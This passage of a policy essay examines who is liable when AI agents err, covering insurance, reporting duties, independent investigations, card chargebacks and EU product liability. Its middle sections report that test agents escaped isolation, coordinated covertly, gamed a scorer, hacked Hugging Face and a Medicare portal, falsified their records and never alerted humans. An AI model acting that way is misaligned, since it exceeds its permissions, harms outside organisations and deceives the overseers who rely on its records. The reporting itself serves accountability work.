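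Contracts have limits. A patient who never agreed to the vendor's terms can still sue the vendor, whatever the clinic signed. Some countries also refuse to enforce certain exclusions, such as the United Kingdom, whose Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. AB 316 bars one defense in court but doesn't stop two companies from agreeing on who will finally pay. The AI LEAD Act has a title on unconscionable limits to liability, which suggests that its sponsors saw contract terms as a way around the rest of the bill.

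### Insurance

A business that cannot pass a loss back to its vendor may hope to pass it to an insurer. Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, so the insurer and the policyholder may learn what is covered only after a claim. Insurers have begun to remove that uncertainty. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

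Insurers are also selling specialised cover. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays certain claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example when a chatbot's accuracy drops well below its initial level. Such a policy might not cover the glove order. If the insurer expected the agent to get 1% of orders wrong, one wrong order would not show that the agent had underperformed. General liability insurance would not help much either, even without an AI exclusion, because it mainly covers injury and property damage. The clinic would need a policy that covers financial loss from an agent's mistakes.

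Legislators could require operators to buy insurance, as they do for drivers. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance. The proposal capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. The European Commission did not adopt that plan.

Compulsory insurance would deal with firms that can't afford to pay for the harm they cause. If the vendor with €4 million in assets had full cover, its victims would be paid. If the insurer could verify that the vendor had the €50,000 checking system, it could also cut the annual premium by about €100,000, the expected harm the system would prevent. That would give the vendor a reason to buy the system. But if the insurer can't tell careful vendors from careless ones, it will charge them the same, and buying the system won't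 lower the vendor's premium.

Insurers have little history for estimating losses from AI agents. Many losses may also occur at the same time, because thousands of vendors can depend on the same model and a faulty update could affect all of them in one week. Compulsory insurance would let insurers decide which vendors may operate, since a vendor that nobody will insure would have to close. Compulsory insurance therefore seems more workable for narrow uses with measurable failures, such as purchasing within a spending limit, than for every kind of agent.

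### Making the agent itself a legal person

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the most advanced autonomous robots should become "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not pursue the idea.

A company is a legal person without a mind or a body, and people trade with it because it can own property and pay debts. Similarly, an agent with its own legal status and a compulsory minimum balance could compensate a merchant at once, even if nobody could find its principal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make the more ambitious argument that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have more to gain from cooperating with humans and more to lose from conflict. That would give the systems the stake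 that Bovens's idea of accountability requires, but only if they have lasting goals that losing property would frustrate. A purchasing agent that stops running when its order is complete has no obvious goals of this kind.

The main objection is that legal personality could protect the people behind the agent. A vendor could give each agent €5,000, let it take risks worth millions and tell victims that only the agent was responsible. The California committee cites the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that personhood for AI could let those who profit from it avoid liability. Compulsory insurance could reduce this danger, but it would work just as well if the vendor were the insured party.

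It is also unclear what would count as the legal person, because a vendor can run a hundred copies of an agent, update their underlying model and delete any of them. If each running copy were a separate person, its owner could shut it down before a hearing. Treating the whole product as one person might make every customer's agent answerable for one clinic's order.

A more modest option would give agents legal duties without rights or property. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), and want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law. A court could then ask whether an agent had done something the law forbids, without first deciding what its developer intended, and impose the consequences on the company. This would avoid some of the difficulty over knowledge in the LASST case. Senator Warner, whose draft bill has a related aim, wants agents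 to operate like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, 2026).

Such duties would help when an agent does something that is illegal for anyone, such as breaking into a server. They would help the clinic less, because buying non-sterile gloves is legal. A fiduciary duty might have required the agent to check the merchant's listing before spending €4,800 of the clinic's money, but the clinic would still have to collect from the vendor.

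## How incidents are investigated, audited and reported

Any claim against a developer needs evidence, and the developer usually holds most of it. Outsiders can get that evidence through an investigation, an audit or an incident report, but people often expect one of these to serve the purpose of another.

An *investigation* examines what happened in a particular case and why. Someone who investigated the glove order could find that the agent relied on a false web page, but wouldn't learn how carefully the vendor handles its other orders. An *audit* checks whether an organisation meets a standard. An auditor might sample a hundred orders and confirm that the vendor's software checked product claims against a second source each time, as the vendor's policy requires. The vendor could pass and still buy a clinic the wrong gloves the next day, because the policy was poor or the sample missed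 the failure. An *incident report* is a notice that a company must send, usually to a regulator, when a defined event occurs. It records what the company admitted to knowing by a certain date. It can't establish much else, because the company is reporting on itself and writes the report early.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intruder without OpenAI's help. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's monitoring software connected several warning signs earlier that week. Hugging Face closed the hole, told law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists. It also used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions in hours instead of days. The log showed what the intruder had done on Hugging Face's systems, but the company still didn't know which model the attacking agents used or whose agents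 they were.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies, each with part of the evidence, linked the attack on Hugging Face to activity on OpenAI's systems. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems, which responders didn't yet connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

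In its first public statement, released the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI's technical report mostly supports the sources. A later intrusion into OpenAI's systems set off the alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

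There had been earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) picked these out as the main news in the technical report:

- On or around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
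- On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack began within days.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood in early July that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI built this monitoring after it knew what to look for, and the outside investigators had no mandate to test it.

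### What the outside investigators had to work with

OpenAI invited two non-profits to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did the work, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the conditions they worked under.

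The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine: the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would help. The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, because they repeatedly found that the evidence was incomplete.

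| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 agent transcripts, then some 200 more; 1.2 million message-board entries, which arrived late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with time to study them and the message board | A better picture of how agents coordinated, but the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity |
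| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple, transparent search, some of which they already had | Who had written which messages, and that agents had falsified parts of the record |

Between the first two visits, the investigators proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the data they already had, saying a complete set would take much longer. It provided most of what the investigators wanted only after they warned in their second draft that they might be missing important events. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, the public would probably not have learned about the falsified records.

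The investigators also tested whether the final set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the message-board activity. Other investigators who depend on files the company selected could use the same check if they have a second source to sample from.

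Their main finding was that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Of all the agents, only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that the models broke in to obtain solutions to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore do little to prevent break-ins by agents whose task has no legitimate answer.

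The classification behind that finding is rough, however. An AI system sorted 100 agents by their stated motives. It classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' work as the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check the sorting in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

The investigators acknowledge other weaknesses. They couldn't run the internal model that had driven most of the attack, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that an agent had disguised. The disguised actions they found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They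 found no sign that it had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

### Who controlled what the public read

Both accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages and the investigators' to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to confirm its claims, so neither account is a check on the other.

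OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and they said it had not. Their private report contained more than a hundred excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish at most thirty verbatim, so they paraphrased others. The arrangement seems to have worked tolerably here, because the published version still contains much that embarrasses OpenAI.

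The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Money was less of a problem than the need for goodwill, because METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. In a footnote, the investigators admit they knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt that, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been different if they had not needed another invitation.

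### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test when a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it some information. The agent got around the block and read non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says the information the agent accessed consisted of aggregate statistics and file names, and both OpenAI and the government say there is no evidence that it reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

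OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion caused more anger than the intrusion itself. Australian systems never detected the intrusion. OpenAI found it in August, during a review of agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face breach, and told the government on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI sent the notice by email to a public mailbox for disclosures and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The delay lasted between ten and forty days, during which the portal's owner could not look for damage or fix the vulnerability.

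The Australian government also took time to report the breach. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, passed the matter to the national cyber security centre five days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying that the inquiry would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. A parliamentary hearing followed in October. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

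| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First access to internal systems or files | 11 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, in August |
| When the victim learned whose agent it was | 20 July, after nine days | 10 September, after twelve weeks |
| Who held the evidence | Hugging Face had a log of the attack; OpenAI had the agents' transcripts | The government had the portal; OpenAI had the agent's records |
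| Who chose the investigator | OpenAI for the agents' behaviour; Hugging Face for its own systems | The Australian government |

In both cases, only OpenAI had the records that could explain why the agents acted as they did. Australia didn't need OpenAI's permission to investigate, and its task force can consider whether anyone committed a crime. But a forensic examination of the portal can show only what the agent did there. The government depends on records that OpenAI provides, or that a court can make it provide, to learn the agent's instructions and reasoning.

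### Duties to report

Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents, or soon will. The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and for the high-risk systems whose logging duties the EU has postponed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models.

| Law | Applies from | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
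|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2025 | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In practice, with the postponed rules, from December 2027 | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |
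| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A state office for AI oversight |

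Four kinds of critical safety incident trigger reporting under SB 53. The first is death or bodily injury caused by stolen or altered model weights, and the second is death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

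The Medicare incident fits none of these, and the Hugging Face breach could fit only the last. Agents falsified their records during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. But they were mostly trying to fool a scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this isn't deception of the developer. So the leading American state law might not have required a report of either intrusion into another organisation's computers, even though one was among the most serious yet known. The European code fits better because it names cyberattacks, although OpenAI could point out that the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that wasn't for sale in Europe.

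When a reporting deadline starts is nearly as important. If it starts only once a developer *determines* that an incident has occurred, the developer can spend weeks validating the incident first. OpenAI gave such validation as the reason for its delay with Australia. A duty that began with a reasonable suspicion would be stricter but would produce more false alarms.

Reports under these rules also go to a regulator, and none of the rules requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agents entered. Data-breach laws generally put the duty to report on whoever held the data, but Services Australia couldn't report a breach it hadn't noticed. It would be sensible to require the developer to send a short notice within a day or two of a credible suspicion, to someone at the affected organisation who can act on it, and a fuller account later. OpenAI gave Hugging Face prompt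 notice, contacting it on the day OpenAI found the credentials. Such a notice would sometimes be wrong, as OpenAI's first public statement was about the agents' motive, but a victim can change its passwords without knowing the motive.

### Audits and people inside the building

Audits, unlike incident reports, can take place when nothing has gone wrong. In Illinois, SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers. The White House accord of 29 September relies on companies' promises instead. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory that dropped its auditor would risk little more than bad publicity.

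The value of an audit depends on the standard used. Under a rule OpenAI adopted after the breach, staff who receive one of its most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could count how often staff followed this rule over a year. In June, before the rule existed, an auditor reviewing the decision to let the test continue might have found no standard that it broke. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own rules, but someone else has to judge whether those rules are good enough.

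Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for long periods and watch models and safeguards as they change, might do some of both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator would already have known where the logs were and could have asked about the June alert when it was raised. METR and Redwood, by contrast, spent much of their first visit working out what data existed.

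Evaluators who spend a long time embedded in a company may come to share its view of which risks are normal. They also need someone outside the company to report to. If they can report only to management, the arrangement gives management better advice but doesn't create a new forum for accountability. The pledges would mean more if they specified what evaluators can see, whom they can warn, and whether the company can dismiss them for what they write.

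### Keeping the evidence

Incidents can't be properly investigated, audited or reported if the evidence is gone. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve forensic records, and the Hugging Face case shows why such a rule is needed. A security team's first job is to stop an attack, and doing so can destroy evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down programs the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding compromised machines. They also saved a copy of the message board that day, which the investigators needed to test whether their transcripts were complete.

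Automatic resets had already wiped parts of many transcripts, other transcripts broke off early, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover when each action happened with the time and computing power available. A duty to preserve records that began only after an incident would have come too late for these. To keep such records, developers would have to save time-stamped transcripts by default for any agent that can reach outside systems, even by accident, and stop routine deletion when someone raises an alarm.

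The model is evidence too, since nobody can replay a run without it. OpenAI encrypted the internal model and moved it to restricted storage, which was a sensible way to contain it. It then told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers couldn't use the model. A law on forensic records should therefore cover model weights and specify who may run them, in what kind of isolation, and for how long.

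### The case for a standing investigator

METR argued for independent inquiries of this kind before it published its own. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants an investigator to establish what the agents did, trace the behaviour to its source, such as training runs that rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's fixes address that source. METR thinks this could take weeks or months and proposes a narrower inquiry first to give the public the basic facts. The Hugging Face investigation was the narrower kind, and no independent investigator has publicly completed a root cause investigation of the incident.

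A permanent public body could investigate incidents without an invitation. It could set its own questions, demand records from every company involved and publish without the subject's approval. It could also compare incidents. Agents run by OpenAI attacked RubyGems in May, entered the Medicare portal in June and broke into Hugging Face in July. Outside researchers with no access to OpenAI's logs pieced together the first incident, a government is investigating the second, and METR and Redwood examined one week of the third. Nobody was responsible for finding out whether the three had a common cause in training. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and wanted the law to require this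 if companies won't agree to it.

Companies are likely to object first on grounds of secrecy. Transcripts can reveal how a developer trains its models, and a detailed account of an attack can help the next attacker. OpenAI removed details from the investigators' report for the first reason. But it also let three outsiders read over a thousand unredacted transcripts, so the main difficulty is deciding what to publish. A public investigator could see everything under a duty of confidence, hear the company's arguments, and then decide itself what to redact.

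Expertise is a harder problem, because few people can do this work and many of those who can are employed by AI companies or depend on their cooperation. An investigator also needs a great deal of computing power and a trustworthy model to read the records. Hugging Face's first attempts at analysis failed because commercial models refused to process real attack code, so it switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. A public body could follow this example and keep several such models ready, which would let it compare their conclusions and avoid relying on the model under investigation to summarise the evidence. It would still need to pay well enough to recruit experts, and six days of analysis cost METR and Redwood about $400,000 in credits, excluding salaries.

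Legal exposure also discourages openness. OpenAI faces lawsuits over the breach, and California has used the company's own published reports against it. Any developer that sees this will consult its lawyers before writing anything candid. According to OpenAI's report, outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were retained to assist its lawyers. In the United States, this arrangement can help keep experts' work out of court. An investigator with legal powers could still get the facts, but people tend to volunteer less when they fear being sued or sacked.

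The usual compromise, as in air accident investigation, is to keep the investigator's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits but let both sides use the underlying records. That seems right for AI incidents too. It would protect an engineer's frank explanation of the June decision without letting the company hide the alert. Victims couldn't rely on the investigator's conclusions, so they would have to find their own experts to interpret the records.

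A standing body would also have to decline most cases. It might investigate any death or any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, and leave the rest to regulators and insurers. A clinic that paid €4,800 for the wrong gloves would fall well below that threshold and would have to demand an explanation itself if it wanted one.

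## How an injured person can contest an agent's action

To contest the €4,800 glove order itself, the clinic needs six things, and it is better placed on some than on others.

| What a complainant needs | The clinic's position |
|---|---|
| Notice that an agent acted | Good, because the agent was its own. The merchant may not have known that software placed the order. |
| Someone to complain to | The merchant, the bank that issued its card, and the vendor. It has no contract with the operator of the comparison agent. |
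| Access to evidence | It has its settings, the order and the gloves. The vendor and the operator hold most of the rest. |
| A rule on who must prove what | The rule differs between forums and often decides the case when records are missing. |
| A decision-maker | A bank, a card network, an arbitrator or a judge, depending on where it complains. |
| A remedy worth its cost | It can recover €4,800 at most. |

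The last row rules out much ordinary litigation. If the clinic has a 60% chance of recovering all its money, its claim is worth €2,880 before costs. An expert who charged €3,000 to replay the order would cost the clinic more than that, unless the losing side had to pay the fee.

### The card dispute, step by step

Complaining to the bank that issued the clinic's card is usually the cheapest option. Card networks let a buyer's bank reverse a payment (a chargeback), and their rules cover business cards as well as personal ones. Visa processed a record 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to a news digest by the law firm Constantine Cannon (2026).

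If the clinic paid by Visa card, the dispute would go roughly like this:

1. The clinic tells its bank what went wrong, and the bank matches the complaint to one of Visa's reason codes.
2. If the claim fits a code, the bank files the dispute and usually credits the clinic. The merchant's bank takes the money from the merchant.
3. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence against the claim.
4. If the two banks still disagree after another exchange, Visa can decide.

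Neither Visa nor Mastercard has published a reason code for agents' mistakes, according to Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The clinic therefore has to choose between codes written for human shoppers. The two closest are code 10.4, for online payments that the cardholder says they didn't authorise, and code 13.3, for goods that are defective or not as described.

The first would probably fail because the clinic set up the agent and the order was within its limit. Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 also make a cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). Chargeflow sells dispute software to merchants, so its advice favors them, but the law firm FBT Gibbons also found explicit rules on agents in Visa's April edition. At that time, Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention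 agents.

A claim that the gloves were not as described is more promising, but Visa generally requires the buyer to first return the goods or try to. The clinic would file its mandate, any copy of the web page and photographs of the box. The merchant would file its listing from the day of the order, the order confirmation and proof of delivery. The outcome then depends mostly on who called the gloves sterile.

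| What the evidence shows | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The merchant's listing called the gloves sterile | The clinic gets its money back |
| The merchant wrote the false text on the other web page | The clinic has a good case, if it can prove who wrote the text |
| A stranger wrote the text, and the merchant's listing was accurate | The merchant keeps the money |
| Nobody can show what the listing said that day | The clinic probably gets its money back |

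In the last row, the merchant loses because it has to show that the goods matched the listing. In court, the clinic would normally have to prove its case, so the same gap in the record would count against the clinic. The card rule is reasonable for listings, since a merchant can easily keep a copy of its own page. It is harder to defend when the missing record is the clinic's instruction to its agent, which the merchant never saw.

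Merchants also lose some of their usual evidence when an agent buys. They often answer a fraud claim with the customer's internet address, device and browsing history, but for an agent's order these may all belong to the company that runs the agent. Since 24 October, Visa has let merchants rely on a customer's earlier undisputed purchases at other shops as well as at their own. According to Chargeflow, login details from an agent provider reportedly count too. These records can show that a customer regularly buys through an agent, but not whether the customer asked for a particular item, such as sterile gloves.

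Visa requires an order confirmation to be available for at least 120 days, and generally gives a buyer 120 days to file this kind of dispute. A clinic that leaves the box unopened in a storeroom for six months may therefore lose its claim and part of the evidence.

New records of a buyer's instructions may help an injured person contest an agent's purchase, though they do not settle who bears a loss. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links a buyer's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase in a record that every party can consult in a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, has drafted a shared service for storing and retrieving what a buyer authorised.

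### Authorised but mistaken

Payment rules mostly depend on whether the customer authorised a payment, and a bad purchase by a genuine agent is hard to classify as either authorised or unauthorised. FBT Gibbons calls such a purchase "misauthorized", meaning that the principal delegated something and the agent used a genuine account, but the purchase was not what the principal intended.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes an imagined case in which an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the traveller's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller never wanted a ticket she couldn't use, but the airline sold her a valid one, her bank accepted a genuine credential,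 and the agent's vendor followed her settings. A perfect log would support all four parties, so it wouldn't settle their dispute over who carries the risk of a condition that nobody wrote down.

Always making the principal pay doesn't work well, because vendors then have little reason to make their agents ask questions. Always allowing a refund doesn't either, because merchants end up paying when principals change their minds. Goodwin warns that a customer who merely dislikes an agent's choice may describe it as a failed delivery, since American credit card law allows complaints about failed delivery.

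It would be better to put the loss on whoever could most easily have avoided the mistake. In the Paris case that is probably the agent's vendor, whose product could have asked one question. In the glove case, the vendor could have made its agent read the merchant's listing. But a chargeback only moves money between the buyer's side and the merchant's side, so it cannot make the vendor bear the loss. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service launched on 13 November, the company neither decides nor funds chargebacks unless the law requires it, according to Chargeflow. The clinic would need a separate claim against its vendor, under a contract that may cap what it can recover.

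American Express, by contrast, announced in April 2026 that it would in future protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. Its *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to American Express credit cards issued in the United States. The agent must have registered with the company and sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. The purchase must differ from those instructions, and the customer must first try to return it. American Express may refuse a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

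An American clinic whose instructions said "sterile surgical gloves" might qualify, but one whose instructions said only "medical supplies" would not. This protection is the most direct answer so far to authorised mistakes, though it doesn't cover the conditions people are most likely to leave unstated. American Express also doesn't say in the announcement whether it would try to recover the money from the merchant or the agent's vendor. If it never recovered money from the vendor, the customer would be protected but the vendor would have no new reason to take care.

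Software can also make a mistake when it turns a request into rules. An article in Fortune (2026) describes a design in which the agent's provider keeps the customer's original words, converts them into limits that other systems can enforce, and shows the customer those limits for approval. An investigator could then compare the original words with the approved limits. If the clinic had typed "sterile gloves for surgery" and approved a rule that specified only "gloves", the investigator would see that the provider translated the request badly and that the clinic missed a chance to correct it.

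### Why firms have less protection

Payment laws protect consumers much more than businesses, as the table shows.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Payment nobody authorised | Authorised but mistaken purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E (debit cards and electronic transfers) | Consumers | Limits the consumer's loss | No general right to a refund |
| US Regulation Z (credit cards) | Mainly consumers | Limits the cardholder's loss | A consumer can dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
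| Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A (wire transfers and commercial payment orders) | Bank and customer, largely by agreement | Can bind the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | No general right to a refund |
| EU Payment Services Directive | Everyone, but firms can agree to weaker protection | The bank must normally refund by the end of the next business day | A narrow right when a payee charges an unexpectedly high amount |

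Lawyers disagree about how well Regulation E fits agents. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a consumer who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. FBT Gibbons thinks a consumer could still argue that she never authorised the particular purchase. Goodwin has the stronger position because the regulation's official commentary makes a consumer fully liable when someone she gave access to exceeds the authority she gave them, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The commentary is about people, such as relatives and co-workers, which leaves a little room to argue that software is different.

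The EU directive generally puts the burden of proof on the bank. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must show that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. A record that someone used the card may not be enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. But a bank and a business customer can agree to drop this rule and the cap on the customer's losses. Some countries extend consumer protection to very small firms, which might include the clinic.

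The directive also gives a limited refund right for some authorised payments. It applies when the payer didn't approve an exact amount and the payee then charged more than the payer could reasonably have expected. That could help a consumer whose agent agreed to an unreasonably high hotel bill, though courts haven't settled how the right applies to agents. It wouldn't help the clinic, because the price of the gloves was not the problem.

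The EU reached political agreement on replacement payment rules in November 2025, but they don't apply yet. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Chargeflow reports that the act would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract an agent makes, only those within set limits, or none. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, and it would not protect a clinic that buys as a business.

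### When the evidence is missing

Courts have several ways to help a claimant when another company holds the evidence.

One is to assume the worst about evidence that a party withholds. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. By the same reasoning, a court could assume that a web page the comparison agent's operator refused to produce would have helped the clinic.

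Modern American courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant information once it should expect a lawsuit. If it fails and nobody can replace the information, the court can act to repair the harm. But the court may not tell a jury to presume that the information was unfavourable unless the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

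If the operator routinely deleted the page after 30 days and first heard from the clinic on day 45, the rule would probably not help. It also doesn't cover information that the operator never recorded. On the day the nurse opens the box, the clinic should therefore ask every company involved to preserve its records, without waiting to find out who was at fault.

Courts can also require several defendants to explain themselves. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient in California woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't say who had caused it. The state's Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against the doctors and nurses who had controlled his body or the equipment, and left them to explain the injury. Someone harmed by a chain of agents from different companies is in a similar position. But the defendants in *Ybarra* worked together and had an unconscious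 patient in their care, and judges have been reluctant to extend the ruling far.

Srinivasan suggests a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility when agents from different companies combine without direct human authorisation. In the glove case, that developer would probably be the vendor of the purchasing agent. The presumption would give the vendor a reason to keep records of each handoff and to choose partners that do the same. It could also make the vendor pay for someone else's mistake, so the vendor would need a fair chance to rebut the presumption.

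Having the evidence doesn't guarantee that a court will rely on it. In August 2025 the American federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence for public comment. If a party offered a machine's output without an expert witness, and the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony, the output would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. It would have to help the court, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

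The rule probably would not cover a log entry that gives the time of the payment. It would cover a program's conclusion that the comparison agent caused the bad order, because experts give that kind of opinion. With the error rates measured so far, such a conclusion would have trouble meeting the rule's standard. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts, whom the other side can cross-examine. The comment period closed in February 2026. The draft is not in force, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

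### The new European product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, puts an injured patient in a much better position than the clinic. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Its definition of a product expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, so an AI agent sold as an online service can be a product. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

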